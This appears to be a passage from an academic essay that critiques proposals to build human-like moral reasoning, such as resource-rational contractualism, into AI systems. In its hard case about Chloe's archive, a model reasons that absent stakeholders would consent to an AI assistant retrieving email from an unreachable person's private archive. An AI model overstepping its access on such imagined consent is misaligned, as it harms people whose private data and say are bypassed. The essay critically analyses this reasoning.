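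A machine can get some of these inputs more easily than a human observer can. A system that plans its actions explicitly already has the plan, so it doesn't have to infer its own intention. Moral grammar and the counterfactual test of intention therefore look more practical as checks on a machine's own plans than as ways of judging strangers. Inverse planning would still be useful for working out what people want and for predicting how they will interpret the machine's actions.

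Welfare weights are the easiest to inspect, but they are easy to misread because a number doesn't show the reason behind it. Bargaining requires the most information, and of the kind a machine is least likely to have about an absent person. Universalization requires only a headcount and a forecast, though someone still has to choose how to describe the act.

A person can check these things only if the program calculates with them. In the RRC experiment, the language models wrote out a negotiation in prose, with no explicit calculation.

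### The argument for copying people

The proposals draw on an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems will face conflicts of interest that existing rules don't settle.
2. People handle such conflicts well, even with little time and information.
3. Models of moral cognition describe how they do it.
4. A procedure that works well for people will also work well for machines.
5. So developers should build these procedures into machines.

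The first premise is reasonable. The second is doubtful as a description, because people overlook relevant facts, favour inaction and overestimate how far others agree with them. They also differ in whether they follow rules or bargain, so a developer who wants to copy human judgment must first decide whose to copy. Awad and colleagues accept that human judgment is flawed. They would start from it and ask what people would decide without bias or confusion. This is sensible, but someone has to decide which preferences are biases. A preference for sparing the young, for example, might be a bias or a moral judgment worth keeping.

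"Well" is also a moral assessment, and no experiment on how people judge can show that they judge as they should. Levine and colleagues avoid this problem by defending contractualism separately, arguing that a fair agreement benefits everyone and stops one party from dominating the others. Human psychology then provides only candidate shortcuts, which researchers can keep or discard depending on how closely they approximate such an agreement. This is a better argument than the one above, but it makes the evidence about human judgment much less important, because a shortcut that no human uses would be just as acceptable if it came closer to the agreement.

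The third premise is hard to support with models that mostly fit average verdicts and often can't show which steps an individual took. This matters less to developers than to psychologists, because if a procedure gives good answers, it doesn't matter to a user whether people reach them in another way.

Resource rationality itself calls the fourth premise into question, because the best shortcut depends on what is scarce. In the toy formula for RRC, imagining a negotiation was worth a person's extra effort once the stakes exceeded 20. If a computer needed only a hundredth of that extra effort, the threshold would drop to 0.2, and the machine should hardly ever rely on the rule. But this assumes that the machine imagines the negotiation as accurately as a person would. It often lacks information about what Dr. Chen wants, and more computation won't provide that, so when the stakes are high,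 it should usually ask him or wait.

Levine and colleagues reply that machines also have limited time, money and data, and that their proposal adapts the methods to the strengths and weaknesses of AI. Their more persuasive reply is that people write rules for readers who understand what the rules are for. People may interpret a sign that reads "emergency vehicles only" as allowing an ordinary car carrying a doctor to an emergency, but not an ambulance whose driver is visiting a friend. A machine that can't predict how people interpret such signs will misread them. This is a strong reason for machines to *model* human moral reasoning, though a machine could predict how people will read a sign without making its own decisions in the same way.

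Machines may also have reasons unrelated to effort for following rules. Another of the June 2026 commentaries suggests that people expect friends and family to consider their particular wishes, but expect strangers in public to follow rules visibly. Many people will meet an AI system as a stranger, and they can check whether it has obeyed a rule much more easily than whether it has imagined their wishes correctly.

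Levine and colleagues' example of a noisy party shows a safer use of the theory. A town bans noise after 10pm, but everyone within earshot of a New Year's Eve party has agreed to it. The police don't know this and would enforce the ban, but an AI system that knew could recommend an exception. The neighbours have actually consented, so the system only has to pass on information that the police lack.

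### Who is party to the agreement

In another of the hard cases, an AI assistant can save a project by retrieving an old work email from the private archive of Chloe, who is away and unreachable. Given the negotiation prompt, DeepSeek R1 listed Chloe, her director, the team, the company and its clients, and concluded that they would all agree. It did not list the people who had written to Chloe, although their messages might be in the same archive. A different list could have produced a different agreement, and bargaining theory does not determine who should be listed.

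The difficulty is greater for those who can't bargain, such as the animals and future generations that Lloyd discusses. A developer can include them by giving them imaginary representatives, but then the developer has decided that they count. Procedure also matters to the people on the list. According to research that Mullen and Bauman cite, a fair procedure is consistent, unbiased and open to correction, and gives people a say. An imagined negotiation gives Chloe no say, and she may learn of it only from the access logs.

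In response, Levine and colleagues suggest having several AI systems argue for different stakeholders while a human committee accepts or rejects the result. They would also take rules from democratic institutions, which already have procedures for deciding who gets a vote. Gabriel and Franklin, who also co-wrote the original proposal, suggest a larger change in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*. They think a modified version of RRC, centred on impartial deliberation, could identify principles for alignment and guide efficient moral reasoning by AI.

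Impartiality can change the answer considerably. Suppose two people's AI assistants are dividing ten hours on a shared computer. Without a deal, the first person can get six hours elsewhere and the second none. The Nash solution gives the first person eight hours and the second two. Someone who didn't know which of the two they would be, and who valued each extra hour less than the one before, would choose five hours each.

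In the earlier paper *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling argued that it is not enough for AI to follow human intentions or to be helpful, honest and harmless. In their view, neither standard gives adequate guidance when a system affects several parties, and alignment should treat everyone's claims fairly. Researchers have also tested impartial deliberation with people. Nautilus' *Who should make the rules that govern AI* describes five studies, with 2,508 participants in total, that used Rawls's veil of ignorance to choose principles for AI.

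The veil of ignorance removes the stronger party's advantage, but a designer still has to specify whose position the deliberator might occupy. A deliberator who might be Chloe or her director will give Chloe's archive some protection, and probably more if they might also be a friend who once wrote to her in confidence.
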